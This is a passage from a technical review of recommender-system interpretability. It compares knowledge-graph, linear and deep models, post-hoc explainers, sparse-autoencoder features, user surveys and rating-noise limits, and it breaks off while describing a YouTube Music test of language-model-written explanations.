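People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their stated interests, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they spent 10% less time on each matching video and skipped these videos slightly more often. Guo and colleagues didn't assign the two groups of videos at random, so the differences may partly reflect the topics people choose to add. A company could see the result as a gain or a loss in accuracy, depending on whether it measures accuracy by likes or watch time.

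### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each link two things, such as "*Alien* was directed by Ridley Scott". If Ben has watched *Alien*, a recommender can follow a path to another film:

Ben → watched *Alien* → directed by Ridley Scott → directed *Blade Runner*

In 2019, Xian and co-authors used reinforcement learning to find such paths. Their system starts at the user and takes up to three steps. At each step, a neural network gives every available link a probability, based on embeddings of the user and the path so far. If the path ends at an item, the system gets a reward that depends on how well the item's embedding matches the user's. Training raises the probability of links that lead to high rewards. To make recommendations, the system explores many likely paths, keeps the most probable one for each item it reaches, and ranks the items by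 their rewards.

The path matters because the system can only recommend items it reaches, but the embeddings determine their order. Suppose paths lead from Ben to *Blade Runner* and *Gladiator*, both directed by Ridley Scott. Both explanations consist of true facts and have the same form, but neither shows why *Blade Runner* ranks higher.

A deletion test can also show that the displayed path wasn't necessary for the recommendation. *Alien* and *Blade Runner* share a genre as well as a director. If an engineer deletes the link to Ridley Scott and the system reaches *Blade Runner* through "science fiction" instead, the film can keep the same embedding score and rank even though the displayed reason has changed. Even when only one path is available, a person can't follow how the network chose its links, so the model isn't transparent from input to score.

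Xian and co-authors reported that their path-search system was more accurate than several embedding-based recommenders on four categories of Amazon products. They didn't compare it with a linear item-to-item model, so their results don't show whether the path search improves on simpler methods.

### A linear model given the same graph

Neural models can also use a knowledge graph without producing a path. KGAT, for example, combines the embeddings of entities several links apart. *TailSpec-EASE* (Shen, 2026) compares KGAT with a linear item-to-item model that uses the same graph.

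Shen's model first works out which items share facts, giving more credit for rare facts, such as a particular author, than for common ones, such as a broad genre. This produces a suggested weight *h* from each related item to the target item. The model then learns the actual weights *b* for one target item at a time:

minimise ‖*x* − *Xb*‖² + *λ*‖*b*‖² + *s*‖*b* − *h*‖²

Here *x* is the target item's column of the interaction matrix, and *X* holds the columns of the related items. The first two terms are similar to those in EASE. The third pulls the learned weights towards the suggestions from the graph, with a strength *s* that can be larger for less popular items.

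If there is only one related item, the solution is simple:

*b* = (buyers of both + *s* × *h*) / (buyers of the related item + *λ* + *s*)

Let *λ*, *s* and *h* all be 1. If four people bought the related book and two of them also bought the target book, then *b* = (2 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. Purchases contribute 2/6 and the graph contributes 1/6, so a third of the weight comes from the shared facts. If 400 people bought the related book and 200 of them also bought the target book, *b* is still 0.5, but the graph contributes only 1/402. An engineer can also calculate this split exactly when there are many related items, because *h* enters the solution as a separate term. Unlike the path in the reinforcement-learning system, the split shows the graph's actual effect on the score.

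These are the NDCG@20 scores:

| | MovieLens 1M | Amazon books | Last.fm (music) | Yelp2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT (deep, with graph) | 0.3002 | 0.0986 | 0.0927 | 0.0464 |
| Linear, with graph | 0.2985 | 0.0994 | 0.0914 | 0.0450 |
| Linear, without graph | 0.2969 | 0.0953 | 0.0747 | 0.0442 |
| **KGAT − linear with graph** | **+0.0017** | **−0.0008** | **+0.0013** | **+0.0014** |

The largest relative difference between the two models that used the graph is about 3%, on Yelp2018. On Last.fm, the gap between KGAT and the linear model without the graph is 0.0180, most of which comes from the graph's additional information. Shen tuned the linear model but kept KGAT's original settings, so a better-tuned KGAT might have a larger lead. On MovieLens 1M, full EASE scored 0.3025 without the graph, higher than both models that used it.

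The linear model trained on the Amazon data in 37 seconds on a laptop, while KGAT took 43 minutes on a data-centre graphics card. The linear model was also better at finding books in the less popular half of the catalogue, where its recall at 20 was 0.0553, against KGAT's 0.0453.

Longer paths through the graph added almost nothing to accuracy. On Last.fm validation data, using items that directly share a fact raised NDCG@20 from 0.1130 to 0.1902, but going one step further along the graph gave 0.1893. Longer paths gave no consistent gain on the other three datasets either. For data like these, a short reason such as "by the same author as a book you bought" can account for most of the accuracy the graph adds to the linear model.

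## Explaining a deep recommender after training

A post-hoc explanation leaves a deep model's accuracy unchanged, so the main question is whether the explanation accurately reflects how the model works. Some methods explain one recommendation at a time, usually by naming the user's past actions that led to it. Others look for readable features inside the model's embeddings.

### A simple model fitted around one recommendation

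LIME, a general method from 2016, explains a prediction by approximating the model's behaviour on similar inputs. To explain a recommendation, an engineer makes many variants of the user's history by deleting random items, runs the deep model on each variant, and records the recommended item's score. LIME then fits a linear formula to these scores, giving more weight to variants that resemble the real history, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

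Suppose a deep model recommends *The Godfather Part II* to someone who has watched *The Godfather* and *Goodfellas*, and its scores are:

| Films left in the history | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Only *The Godfather* | 0.80 |
| Only *Goodfellas* | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

If all four variants count equally, the best linear formula gives each film a weight of 0.35. It correctly predicts that deleting both films lowers the score by 0.70. But it also predicts that deleting one film lowers the score by 0.35, when the actual drop is only 0.10 because the other film is nearly enough to keep the score up by itself. No pair of fixed weights can fit all four scores. EASE avoids this problem because its scores are already linear.

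SHAP averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added to the history. If a history has two films, and each raises the model's score by 0.60 when added first and 0.10 when added second, SHAP gives each film 0.35. An exact calculation needs the model's score for every subset of the history, and thirty films have over a billion subsets, so engineers usually approximate.

Salmeron and Arévalo (2026), in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, list heavy computation and sensitivity to the choice of variants among LIME's limitations. The computation isn't always slow. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, timed LIME-RS, a version for recommenders, at under 0.03 seconds per recommended item on three fairly small datasets. SHAP took up to 1.25 seconds.

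### Attention weights

Many deep recommenders, including SASRec, use attention. The network gives each past item a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and takes a weighted average of the items' internal embeddings. Since the model already calculates these weights, it is convenient to present the items with the highest weights as the reasons for a recommendation.

But a weight measures how much of an item's embedding enters the average, and that embedding may have little effect on the score. Suppose a comedy has a weight of 0.7 and a thriller has 0.3. If the comedy's embedding would add 0.1 to the score at full weight and the thriller's would add 0.9, their contributions are 0.07 and 0.27. The thriller contributes almost four times as much despite its lower weight. A real network may also repeat this averaging over several layers, which mixes the items further.

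### The smallest change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest set of the user's past actions whose removal would change the recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) gives the example of a user whose top recommendation is *The Godfather Part II*. If the user had not watched *The Godfather* and *Goodfellas*, the system would have recommended *Apt Pupil*.

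The ACCENT method looks for actions whose removal would close the gap between the recommended item and a possible replacement. Suppose the recommended film scores 0.90 and *Apt Pupil* scores 0.80, a gap of 0.10. Removing *The Godfather* would narrow the gap by 0.06, and removing *Goodfellas* would narrow it by 0.05. Removing *Misery* would widen it, because *Misery* supports *Apt Pupil*. Removing both gangster films would narrow the gap by 0.11, enough to move *Apt Pupil* ahead. ACCENT repeats this for every other item in the top 5, 10 or 20 and keeps the smallest set of actions it finds.

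The exact way to measure an action's influence is to retrain the model without it, which would take far too long for every action of every user. ACCENT estimates the retrained parameters instead:

new parameters ≈ *θ* + (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the current parameters, *n* is the number of training examples, and ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) is the slope of the model's error on action *z*. The matrix *H* measures how sharply the total training error curves around *θ*. To save time, the method updates only the embeddings of the user and item involved, and it estimates a set's influence by adding up those of its members.

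Tran and colleagues then retrained the models without the chosen actions to check the explanations. They used 452 MovieLens users and two deep recommenders, the neural collaborative filter (NCF) and RCF, which uses attention and facts about how films are related. These are the results when replacements came from the top ten:

| Recommender | How the method ranked past films | Predicted replacement came first | Films per explanation |
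|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Influence on the recommended film's score | 56% | 9.5 |
| NCF | ACCENT | 58% | 4.7 |
| RCF | Attention weight | 73% | 7.9 |
| RCF | Attention weight, keeping only films that narrow the gap | 77% | 3.5 |
| RCF | ACCENT | 82% | 2.8 |

Attention did worse than ACCENT on both measures. But ACCENT was also wrong about the replacement for 42% of users of the neural collaborative filter. On that model, the typical error in a set's estimated influence (0.36) was about as large as the spread of the true influences (0.34).

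Even a correct counterfactual can be hard to understand. In one case, ACCENT explained a recommendation of *The Devil's Advocate* by pointing to *Speed*, *Eraser* and *It's a Wonderful Life* in the user's history. Without those three films, the model would have recommended *My Fair Lady* instead. This explanation identifies the films that affected the recommendation but not what connects them.

Salmeron and Arévalo avoid the estimates by retraining the model without whole blocks of data. They sort users and items into groups, remove the block of interactions between one user group and one item group, and retrain, repeating this for each pair of groups. With ten groups of each, this takes 100 retraining runs however many users there are. They found that top-ranked recommendations often depended on particular blocks more than lower-ranked ones did, and that some blocks made recommendations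 worse. However, the explanation depends on how the engineer chooses the groups, and it describes kinds of users, so it can't explain why a film was recommended to a particular person.

### Are accurate recommenders harder to explain?

*On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that explainers did worse when the recommender was more accurate. If this is generally true, a company that keeps a deep model for its accuracy will get worse explanations as the model improves.

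Liu and colleagues trained neural collaborative filters with embeddings of 8 to 32 numbers on MovieLens 100K and explained each one with ACCENT. Longer embeddings reduced the model's squared error. Good explanations tended to be harder to find when the error was below 0.1, meaning that fewer succeeded or they needed more films, and easier to find when it was above 0.1. They suggest that a poorly trained model has little confidence in its top recommendation, so removing a few films easily changes it, while explaining a well-trained model requires more precise estimates of influence.

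The evidence is weak, because the errors in this test came from the training data. A longer embedding can fit past ratings more closely and still predict new ones worse. The study's main comparison, which also includes a Yelp dataset and a factorization machine, even points the other way:

| Recommender and explainer | Dataset | Squared error | Successful explanations | Items per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
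| NCF, ACCENT | MovieLens | 0.022 | 54% | 9.8 |
| NCF, ACCENT | Yelp | 0.113 | 27% | 11.7 |
| Factorization machine, DB-FM | MovieLens | 0.375 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Factorization machine, DB-FM | Yelp | 0.375 | 9% | 1.0 |

Here the recommenders with lower error had more successful explanations, but the datasets and explainers also differ, so this doesn't settle the question either. DB-FM estimates an action's influence by training the finished model a little longer without that action. Liu and colleagues think it fails because the model doesn't forget what it has already learned.

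Liu and colleagues call for finer measures of explanation quality, and the existing ones are clearly flawed. If a user has watched twelve gangster films and all of them support recommending a thirteenth, a faithful explanation has to be long. Scoring by average explanation size penalizes the explainer for that length. The measures therefore partly reflect how hard the model's recommendation is to change, which is separate from whether the explanation is true.

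### A benchmark of eleven explainers

Nguyen and colleagues compared 11 counterfactual explainers on six recommenders and three datasets, using 500 users from each dataset. They deleted actions from a user's history and ran the same model again without retraining it. This tests how the trained model uses a history as input, but not what it learned from that history during training.

In one test, they deleted a user's history in ten steps and recorded the share of steps at which the recommended item stayed in the top five. Starting with the actions that the explainer ranks most important should push the item out quickly, giving a low number. Starting with the least important should leave it there for longer. If an explainer ranked actions at random, the two numbers would be about equal. These are the results for matrix factorization, with the most-important-first number before the slash:

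| | Amazon Fashion | MovieLens 1M | Yahoo music |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-RS | 0.168 / 0.172 | 0.166 / 0.635 | 0.228 / 0.556 |
| ACCENT | 0.170 / 0.169 | 0.209 / 0.572 | 0.279 / 0.479 |
| LXR | 0.148 / 0.192 | 0.153 / 0.533 | 0.187 / 0.564 |

LXR trains a separate model to predict which past actions matter. LXR, LIME-RS and ACCENT all did much better than random ordering on films and music, but on fashion LIME-RS and ACCENT did no better. The average fashion customer has only 5.5 recorded interactions, compared with 95 for a MovieLens user, so deleting almost any of them probably disrupts the recommendation.

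When the explainers chose a specific set of actions to delete, LXR pushed the recommended item out of the top five in 76% of MovieLens cases and ACCENT in 15%. But LXR deleted almost 11 films on average, while ACCENT deleted one. ACCENT did much better in Tran and colleagues' test, where the item only had to drop from first place.

No explainer was best for every recommender. On the fashion data, LXR did well with matrix factorization and the variational autoencoder, but LIME-RS performed much better on DiffRec, a deep model that builds recommendations by gradually removing noise. A company that replaces its recommender therefore can't assume that an explainer that worked on the old model will be faithful to the new one.

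Methods for graph-based recommenders had trouble producing explanations that were both effective and short. On MovieLens 1M, C2Explainer removed items from LightGCN's top five 93% of the time, but it changed about 221,000 interactions, a number equal to 38% of the dataset. UNR-Explainer changed about one interaction and succeeded 13% of the time. On the Yahoo data, the graph methods that didn't run out of memory took 3.5 to 16 minutes to explain one item.

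### Exact explanations for LightGCN

Johnson and Cohen (2026), in *xLightGCN*, describe an exact method for LightGCN and similar models. LightGCN starts with an embedding for every user and item, then repeatedly mixes each one with those of its neighbours in the interaction graph. Unlike most neural networks, it has no non-linear functions, so a user's final embedding is a weighted sum of the starting embeddings of nearby users and items. The score splits up in the same way:

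score of item *i* = the sum of *c*<sub>v</sub> × (*e*<sub>v</sub> · *e*<sub>i</sub>) over every nearby user or item *v*

Here *e*<sub>v</sub> is the starting embedding of *v*, *c*<sub>v</sub> is its weight after all the mixing, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is the final embedding of the recommended item. Each term is an exact contribution, and the method needs no second model. The method can also split the item's final embedding this way.

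The full sum can have thousands of terms, so xLightGCN shows only the largest contributors on the user's side and the item's side. It then recalculates the score from these alone and reports how closely the result matches the original. In the published example, which uses Gowalla location check-in data, the 15 largest contributors on each side gave a score of 1.325 against the model's 1.915, so the explanation covered 69% of the score even though the method is exact. Showing more contributors raises this figure, with diminishing returns. A high figure can also be misleading, because omitted positive and negative contributions may cancel out.

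The method works because LightGCN is linear, so it doesn't extend to recommenders with non-linear layers. It also doesn't explain what each contribution means. For example, a user can learn that another user's embedding added 0.2 to the score, but not which shared taste was responsible.

### Looking for features inside an embedding

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to make a deep recommender's embeddings interpretable. A sparse autoencoder represents each embedding with a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing, such as horror films. Researchers first used this method to study language models, and *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early attempt to apply it to existing recommenders.

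Researchers expect such features because an embedding can store more tastes than it has numbers. If each taste is a direction and each user has only a few tastes, the directions can overlap without causing much confusion. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* that a user's embedding has this structure if it is an average of item embeddings and the user's behaviour is a mixture of types. Someone who is 70% "dog lover" and 30% "new parent" then has an embedding close to 0.7 times the typical dog lover's plus 0.3 times the typical new parent's. It is a hypothesis that deep networks have the same structure.

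Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, insert a sparse autoencoder between the encoder and decoder of a trained recommender. It turns a user embedding *y* into features *z*, then rebuilds the embedding as *ŷ*:

*z* = TopK(ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>(*y* − *b*<sub>d</sub>) + *b*<sub>e</sub>))

*ŷ* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

*W*<sub>e</sub>, *W*<sub>d</sub>, *b*<sub>e</sub> and *b*<sub>d</sub> are learned. ReLU changes negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

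‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the embedding, and the second discourages large feature values.

Suppose the encoder calculates 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05 for four features and *k* is 2. Only the first two stay active. If their directions in the decoder are (1, 0) and (0.2, 1) and *b*<sub>d</sub> is zero, the rebuilt embedding is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.2, 1) = (0.86, 0.30). If the original was (0.90, 0.35), the squared error is 0.0041. In one of Spišák and colleagues' experiments, the embedding had 1,024 numbers and the sparse autoencoder had 8,192 features, with at most 16 active for any user.

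A small rebuilding error doesn't guarantee the same recommendations. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore also run the rebuilt embeddings through the frozen recommender and penalise changes in its scores:

*α*‖*e* − *ẽ*‖² + *β* × average of (*ŷ*<sub>ui</sub> − *ỹ*<sub>ui</sub>)²

Here *e* is an original embedding and *ẽ* is the rebuilt one, and *ŷ*<sub>ui</sub> and *ỹ*<sub>ui</sub> are the recommender's scores for user *u* and item *i* before and after rebuilding. When *β* was zero, the top-30 lists from the rebuilt embeddings matched the originals poorly. Raising *β* improved the match, but very high values left more features active at once and made them less coherent. Engineers therefore have to trade faithfulness to the original recommendations against the readability of the features, even though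 the recommender doesn't change.

### Naming and checking the features

Training doesn't produce names for the features. Arviv and colleagues gave the items that activated each feature most strongly to GPT-4.5 and asked it for a common theme. They then checked the name against the dataset's own genre labels. They used sparse autoencoders with 22 features on MovieLens 1M, for both matrix factorization and the neural collaborative filter. These are some of the shares of a feature's 50 strongest films that had the right label:

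| Feature | Matrix factorization | Neural collaborative filter |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 100% | 96% |
| Children's | 88% | 98% |
| Comedy | 100% | 66% |
| Science fiction | 100% | 64% |
| Drama | 98% | 65% |
| Crime | 52% | 48% |

Matrix factorization had a matching feature for 15 of the 16 genres and periods on the list, and the deep model had one for 14. The match averaged 84% for matrix factorization and 77% for the deep model across the 13 genres and periods found in both. Each model also had a feature for popularity, which genre labels would not have revealed. Some mismatches may be due to missing labels, since the crime feature also responded to films with crime themes that MovieLens doesn't list as crime.

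This test covers only the films that activate a feature most. A feature named "horror" may also be weakly active for hundreds of films that aren't horror, and an explanation that uses the name would be wrong for those films.

Spišák and colleagues used the tags that people attach to films. They put one film at a time through the network, noted which features it activated, and matched these with the film's tags. On MovieLens 25M, 88% of tags had highly selective activation patterns in the deep autoencoder of Liang and colleagues. "Quentin Tarantino" was among the most selective and "boring" the least. Because the 88% is a share of tags rather than features, many features could still have no clear meaning. In a version that used the linear model ELSA, only 834 of the 8,192 features were the best match for any tag. One feature was the best match for "Hannibal Lecter", "FBI" and "Anthony Hopkins",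 which is reasonable given the films they share.

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) report a more discouraging result in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*. They trained a 50-feature sparse autoencoder on matrix-factorization embeddings of 182,207 Amazon fashion products. The early features have to reconstruct the embedding on their own, so they should learn broad concepts and leave finer ones to later features. The first 22 features mostly got labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which hardly distinguish one product in a fashion catalogue from another. Only the last 14, or 28% of the total, had clearly specific labels. Each embedding had just 20 numbers, which may have limited what there was to find.

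Kozaczuk and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder's features on data where the right answers were known. They defined 75 types of shopper, had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented users who each mixed two to six types, and trained a transformer on the histories. The sparse autoencoder found directions close to 73 of the 75 types. It was less accurate at measuring how much of each type a user had, with an average similarity to the true mixture of 0.58. The best linear method, given the right answers, could reach only 0.78.

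That test is easier than real life because the researchers built the data from distinct types. They also cite other researchers' findings that sparse autoencoders with a partly random decoder can do as well as fully trained ones in language models. In their own simpler tests, which used averaged item embeddings, the partly random version did as well only when the embeddings were short.

Kozaczuk and colleagues used the named features to search real film histories for audiences with plain-language queries. The features ranked users about as well as those from K-means, a much older clustering method, but covered more of the right people. On purchase data, a similar search for people who had recently had a baby or moved home produced groups in which the event was 5.3 times as common as average. They warn that readable embeddings make it easier to infer such sensitive facts, although a company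 can also find and remove the features responsible.

### What the readable version loses

A company can use a sparse autoencoder in two ways. If it reads the features but still ranks with the original embeddings, accuracy stays the same, but the features describe only an approximation of what the model uses. If it ranks with the embeddings rebuilt from the features, the features produce the scores, but accuracy may drop.

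Spišák and colleagues measured this price for ELSA on MovieLens 25M:

| Active features per user | NDCG@20 kept |
|---|---|
| 8 | 87% |
| 32 | 94% |
| 32, trained to preserve the embedding's direction | 97% |

ELSA's original NDCG@20 was 0.360, so 97% of that is about 0.349. The unmodified deep autoencoder with embeddings of the same length scored 0.334, although the researchers tuned it less thoroughly than its designers had.

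The 97% figure may not hold for deep models. The deep autoencoder's embeddings were hard to rebuild without losing accuracy, and training to preserve their direction made its recommendations much worse. ELSA depends mainly on an embedding's direction, while the deep autoencoder also depends on its length. Spišák and colleagues conclude that earlier work was too optimistic about adding sparse autoencoders to any recommender.

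ELSA's linearity also makes its features more useful as explanations. Apart from a rescaling step, each past film adds a fixed amount to each feature before the cut-off, and each active feature adds a fixed amount to every film's score. A person could follow a score through 32 features if the features were named correctly. The deep autoencoder has non-linear layers between the history and the features, and between the features and the scores, so a person couldn't follow most of the calculation even with the features named.

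Kozaczuk and colleagues' features preserved 96–97% of the variation in embeddings from SASRec and a similar transformer. Ranking accuracy may not be preserved as well, because a small change in an embedding can reorder items with close scores. Alfasi and colleagues compared recommendations from two kinds of sparse autoencoder with each other (AUCs of 0.775 and 0.769), which doesn't show how much accuracy either lost relative to the original model.

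### Steering by changing a feature

If a feature really affects recommendations, changing it should change them in the expected direction. Spišák and colleagues first rescale a user's features so that they sum to 1, then mix in the feature they want to boost:

new features = (1 − *α*) × old features + *α* × chosen feature

Suppose a user's profile has weights of 0.6 for "classic Hollywood" and 0.4 for "musicals". Boosting "David Lynch" with *α* = 0.15 lowers those weights to 0.51 and 0.34 and gives "David Lynch" a weight of 0.15. The decoder then turns these weights into new recommendations. For a real user with similar tastes, boosting the "David Lynch" feature in ELSA added *Mulholland Drive* to the recommendations. Boosting "love story" added *Titanic* but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's existing interests.

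The method worked less well on the deep autoencoder. Boosting the feature that best represented a tag failed completely, because many tags shared the same feature. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy and Gusev, 2025) reports that, in a transformer that uses the order of events, the features were easier to interpret than the original numbers and changing them gave effective control of the model.

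Alfasi and colleagues found six features linked to women's fashion and changed their strength for 50 users:

| Strength of the six features | Women's products in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Halved | 52% |
| Unchanged | 53% |
| Raised by half | 54% |

The effect is in the right direction but very small. The model probably stores the same preference in other features, so an explanation that cites only these six would leave out much of what determines the share of women's products. Changing six random features by the same amounts would help check whether a one-point shift is meaningful.

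Companies can also steer recommendations for their own purposes. Arviv and colleagues increased one feature in Bob Dylan's embedding until he appeared in the top 30 for people who mostly listened to metal, pop or electronic music. To those users, the recommendation would seem to be based on their own taste. A tool that helps engineers understand a model can therefore also be used to mislead its users.

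### Embeddings designed to be readable

Engineers can train the recommender with sparse embeddings from the start instead of adding a sparse autoencoder afterwards. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (Vančura and Alves, 2026) did this with ELSA. Shrinking the embeddings to a tenth of their usual size caused no loss of accuracy, and shrinking them to a hundredth caused a loss of only 2.5%. The active numbers in the embeddings also sorted items into recognisable segments that a shop could use as rows on its home page. Sparse embeddings seem practical for large companies, since *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) mentions an online test of compressed ones in a system with around 100 million items.

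Disentangled embeddings are an older approach. A model such as MacridVAE has an extra training goal that encourages different parts of the embedding to represent different things, so one part might represent genre and another price. Designers hoped this would make recommenders both easier to interpret and more accurate. In a replication study, *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) found that disentanglement was associated with interpretability but had no consistent link to accuracy. An engineer who wants a more readable embedding therefore has some reason to try disentanglement, but needs to measure its effect on accuracy for the model and data in use.

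## What users gain or lose from accuracy and explanations

The engineer P4 predicted that a transparent model would be less accurate and so give users a worse experience. The prediction about users' experience needs its own evidence, because users may not notice a small loss of accuracy, as one user suggested in the same interviews.

### A survey of MovieLens users

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Optimizing For?*, asked active users of MovieLens, a film recommender run by academics, to judge lists from different models. They chose four deep models that had scored well on MovieLens 1M: the neural collaborative filter, the transformers BERT4Rec and SSE-PT, and GLocal-K, which compresses the table of ratings. For comparison, they added matrix factorization and user-based nearest neighbours.

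They trained all six models on 983,376 ratings from 2020 to 2022, then emailed a survey to 3,537 users between April and June 2023. Each person saw four lists of 12 films, three from deep models and one from an older model. The lists gave titles, years and links, but no reasons. For each list, people rated seven qualities on a five-point scale, and 445 people replied. These are the average scores for five of the qualities:

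| | Accuracy | Trust | Transparency | Diversity | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 3.28 | 3.50 | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| Neural collaborative filter (deep) | 3.21 | 3.47 | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.46 |
| User nearest neighbours | 3.01 | 3.23 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| GLocal-K (deep) | 2.88 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.43 | 3.14 |
| SSE-PT (deep) | 2.82 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 3.97 | 3.13 |
| BERT4Rec (deep) | 2.81 | 3.10 | 2.93 | 3.66 | 3.12 |

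Accuracy here means how well the films matched the person's interests. Matrix factorization and the neural collaborative filter did best on accuracy, trust, transparency and satisfaction, with no statistically significant difference between them. The other three deep models did significantly worse on all four measures, but so did user nearest neighbours, an older model whose satisfaction score was almost the same as theirs. The survey is therefore better evidence for matrix factorization than for older models in general.

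The other two qualities were novelty and serendipity, meaning how unexpected the films were. The novelty scores are hard to interpret because the survey question asked how familiar the films were, so a high score may mean that people knew them. GLocal-K had the highest novelty score (3.61) and the lowest serendipity score (2.36). If a high novelty score meant unfamiliar films, GLocal-K's films would be both the least familiar and the closest to what people expected.

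Offline scores were a poor guide to users' judgements of diversity and serendipity. Sun and colleagues calculated diversity on MovieLens 1M from users' film tags. Most of the deep models beat matrix factorization on this measure, and BERT4Rec did best, but survey respondents found matrix factorization's lists more varied than BERT4Rec's. No deep model matched matrix factorization on serendipity offline, yet respondents rated SSE-PT higher, at 3.25 compared with 2.61 for matrix factorization. The offline tests and the survey used different ratings, which may explain part of the mismatch.

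Sun and colleagues don't report NDCG for the lists people judged, so the survey can't show how much satisfaction falls when NDCG drops. They also used the deep models' published settings, which the models' designers had chosen for MovieLens 1M. Better settings for the new data might have raised the scores. Still, the results suggest that accuracy matters to users, since the two lists people found most accurate also satisfied them most. They also suggest that users may not find a model accurate even if it ranks high on an accuracy leaderboard.

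In the survey, transparency scores were highest for matrix factorization, whose factors nobody can read, and lowest for SSE-PT, whose attention weights engineers can inspect. Respondents reported how well they understood why they got these films. Because they saw no explanations, they probably judged whether the films made sense for them. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers often measure transparency by this kind of understanding, although the usual definition is to "explain how the system works".

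In the optional comments, 52 of 294 people asked only for accuracy, 54 wanted accuracy combined with novelty, and 27 wanted transparency. One person wanted "A black box that spits out movies I'll enjoy". Another wanted to know why the system recommended films that seemed very different from their usual choices. The survey went only to active users, and 14% of them replied, so casual viewers may have other priorities.

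### The limit set by noise in ratings

People don't always give the same film the same rating. Someone may give it three stars after a bad day and five a year later, and no model can predict both ratings correctly from the same information. Researchers call this limit on accuracy the "magic barrier". *Users and Noise* (Said, Jain and colleagues, 2012) expressed it mathematically, and *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) explains this in more detail.

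Each rating *r* is the user's average opinion of the item, *μ*, plus a random error *ε* that averages zero:

*r* = *μ* + *ε*

A perfect model would always predict *μ*. Its root-mean-square error, the usual measure for predicted ratings, would then be

limit = √(average variance of *ε*)

Suppose one person rates a film 3 and later 5, and another rates a film 4 both times. Both averages are 4, and the variances are 1 and 0. The average variance is 0.5, so the lower limit on a model's error is √0.5, or about 0.71 stars. A model with a measured error below that limit has probably fitted the noise in that particular set of ratings.

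To estimate the limit for Moviepilot, a commercial film site, researchers asked users in 2011 to re-rate films and collected 6,299 new ratings from 306 people. Having only two ratings per film from each person lowers the estimate, because the formula measures the spread around the average of those same two ratings, which on average gives half the true variance. But if people's tastes had really changed since their first rating, the estimate would be pushed up, because the formula counts that change as noise.

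The limit also varies between people. Said and Bellogín found that users whose ratings varied little within a genre or similar category tended to be more consistent when they rated films again. An item nearest-neighbour model had an error of 11.8 points on a 100-point scale for the most consistent tenth of Moviepilot users, compared with about 29 for all users. Part of this difference is expected because someone who gives every film 70 is perfectly consistent and easy to predict. Even so, the difference means a dataset's users can affect a model's score as much as the model's design does.

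Noise can also make the difference between models look small, because the measured squared error is the sum of the noise variance and the model's own squared error. Suppose noise alone causes an error of 0.8 stars, and two models miss people's average opinions by 0.3 and 0.4 stars. Their measured errors are √(0.64 + 0.09) = 0.85 and √(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.89. The second model is a third further from people's average opinions, but its measured error is only 5% higher.

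### What noise means for small differences in NDCG

The formula applies to errors in predicted ratings, not to NDCG. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) extended the idea to other accuracy metrics. To see how it affects rankings, suppose a person would be equally happy to watch any of ten films tonight, and the data records only the one they chose. A perfect recommender would put those ten films at the top but couldn't predict which one the person would choose. Its average NDCG@10 would be 0.454, not 1. A transparent model scoring 0.40 would reach 88% of that maximum, and a deep model scoring 0.41 would reach 90%.

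Small differences can still be meaningful, because random noise averages out over many users. Suppose the difference between two models' NDCG has a standard deviation of 0.2 across users. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.2/√*n* for *n* users, which is 0.006 for 1,000 users and 0.0002 for a million. A difference of 0.004 could easily be chance with 1,000 users but would be clear with a million. For the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M, the standard error would be 0.0026, so the rule-based model LIA's lead of 0.0036 over the variational autoencoder would be inconclusive.

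A statistically clear difference in accuracy may not matter to users, as with the Netflix models whose offline gains disappeared in live tests. Wang (2025) writes in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* that a 0.1% improvement in accuracy could yield hundreds of millions in economic value. If so, a large platform has good reason to care about small gaps, but only when they carry over to live use. The platform's potential gain is also a poor measure of the loss to any one user.

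### YouTube Music's live test of written reasons

Changing the text beside recommendations can also change how people respond to them. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a YouTube Music shelf that recommends songs and videos the user hasn't played before.

Google's language model Gemini processes a person's full listening history and sorts it into groups of similar music. For each group, it suggests unfamiliar artists and writes a reason for each suggestion. This happens in advance, so the app only has to fetch the text when the person opens the app. The system then checks every suggestion against a database of real artists, because Gemini sometimes generated plausible but fake names such as "Gavin DeBardeleben". It also removes artists the person already knows.

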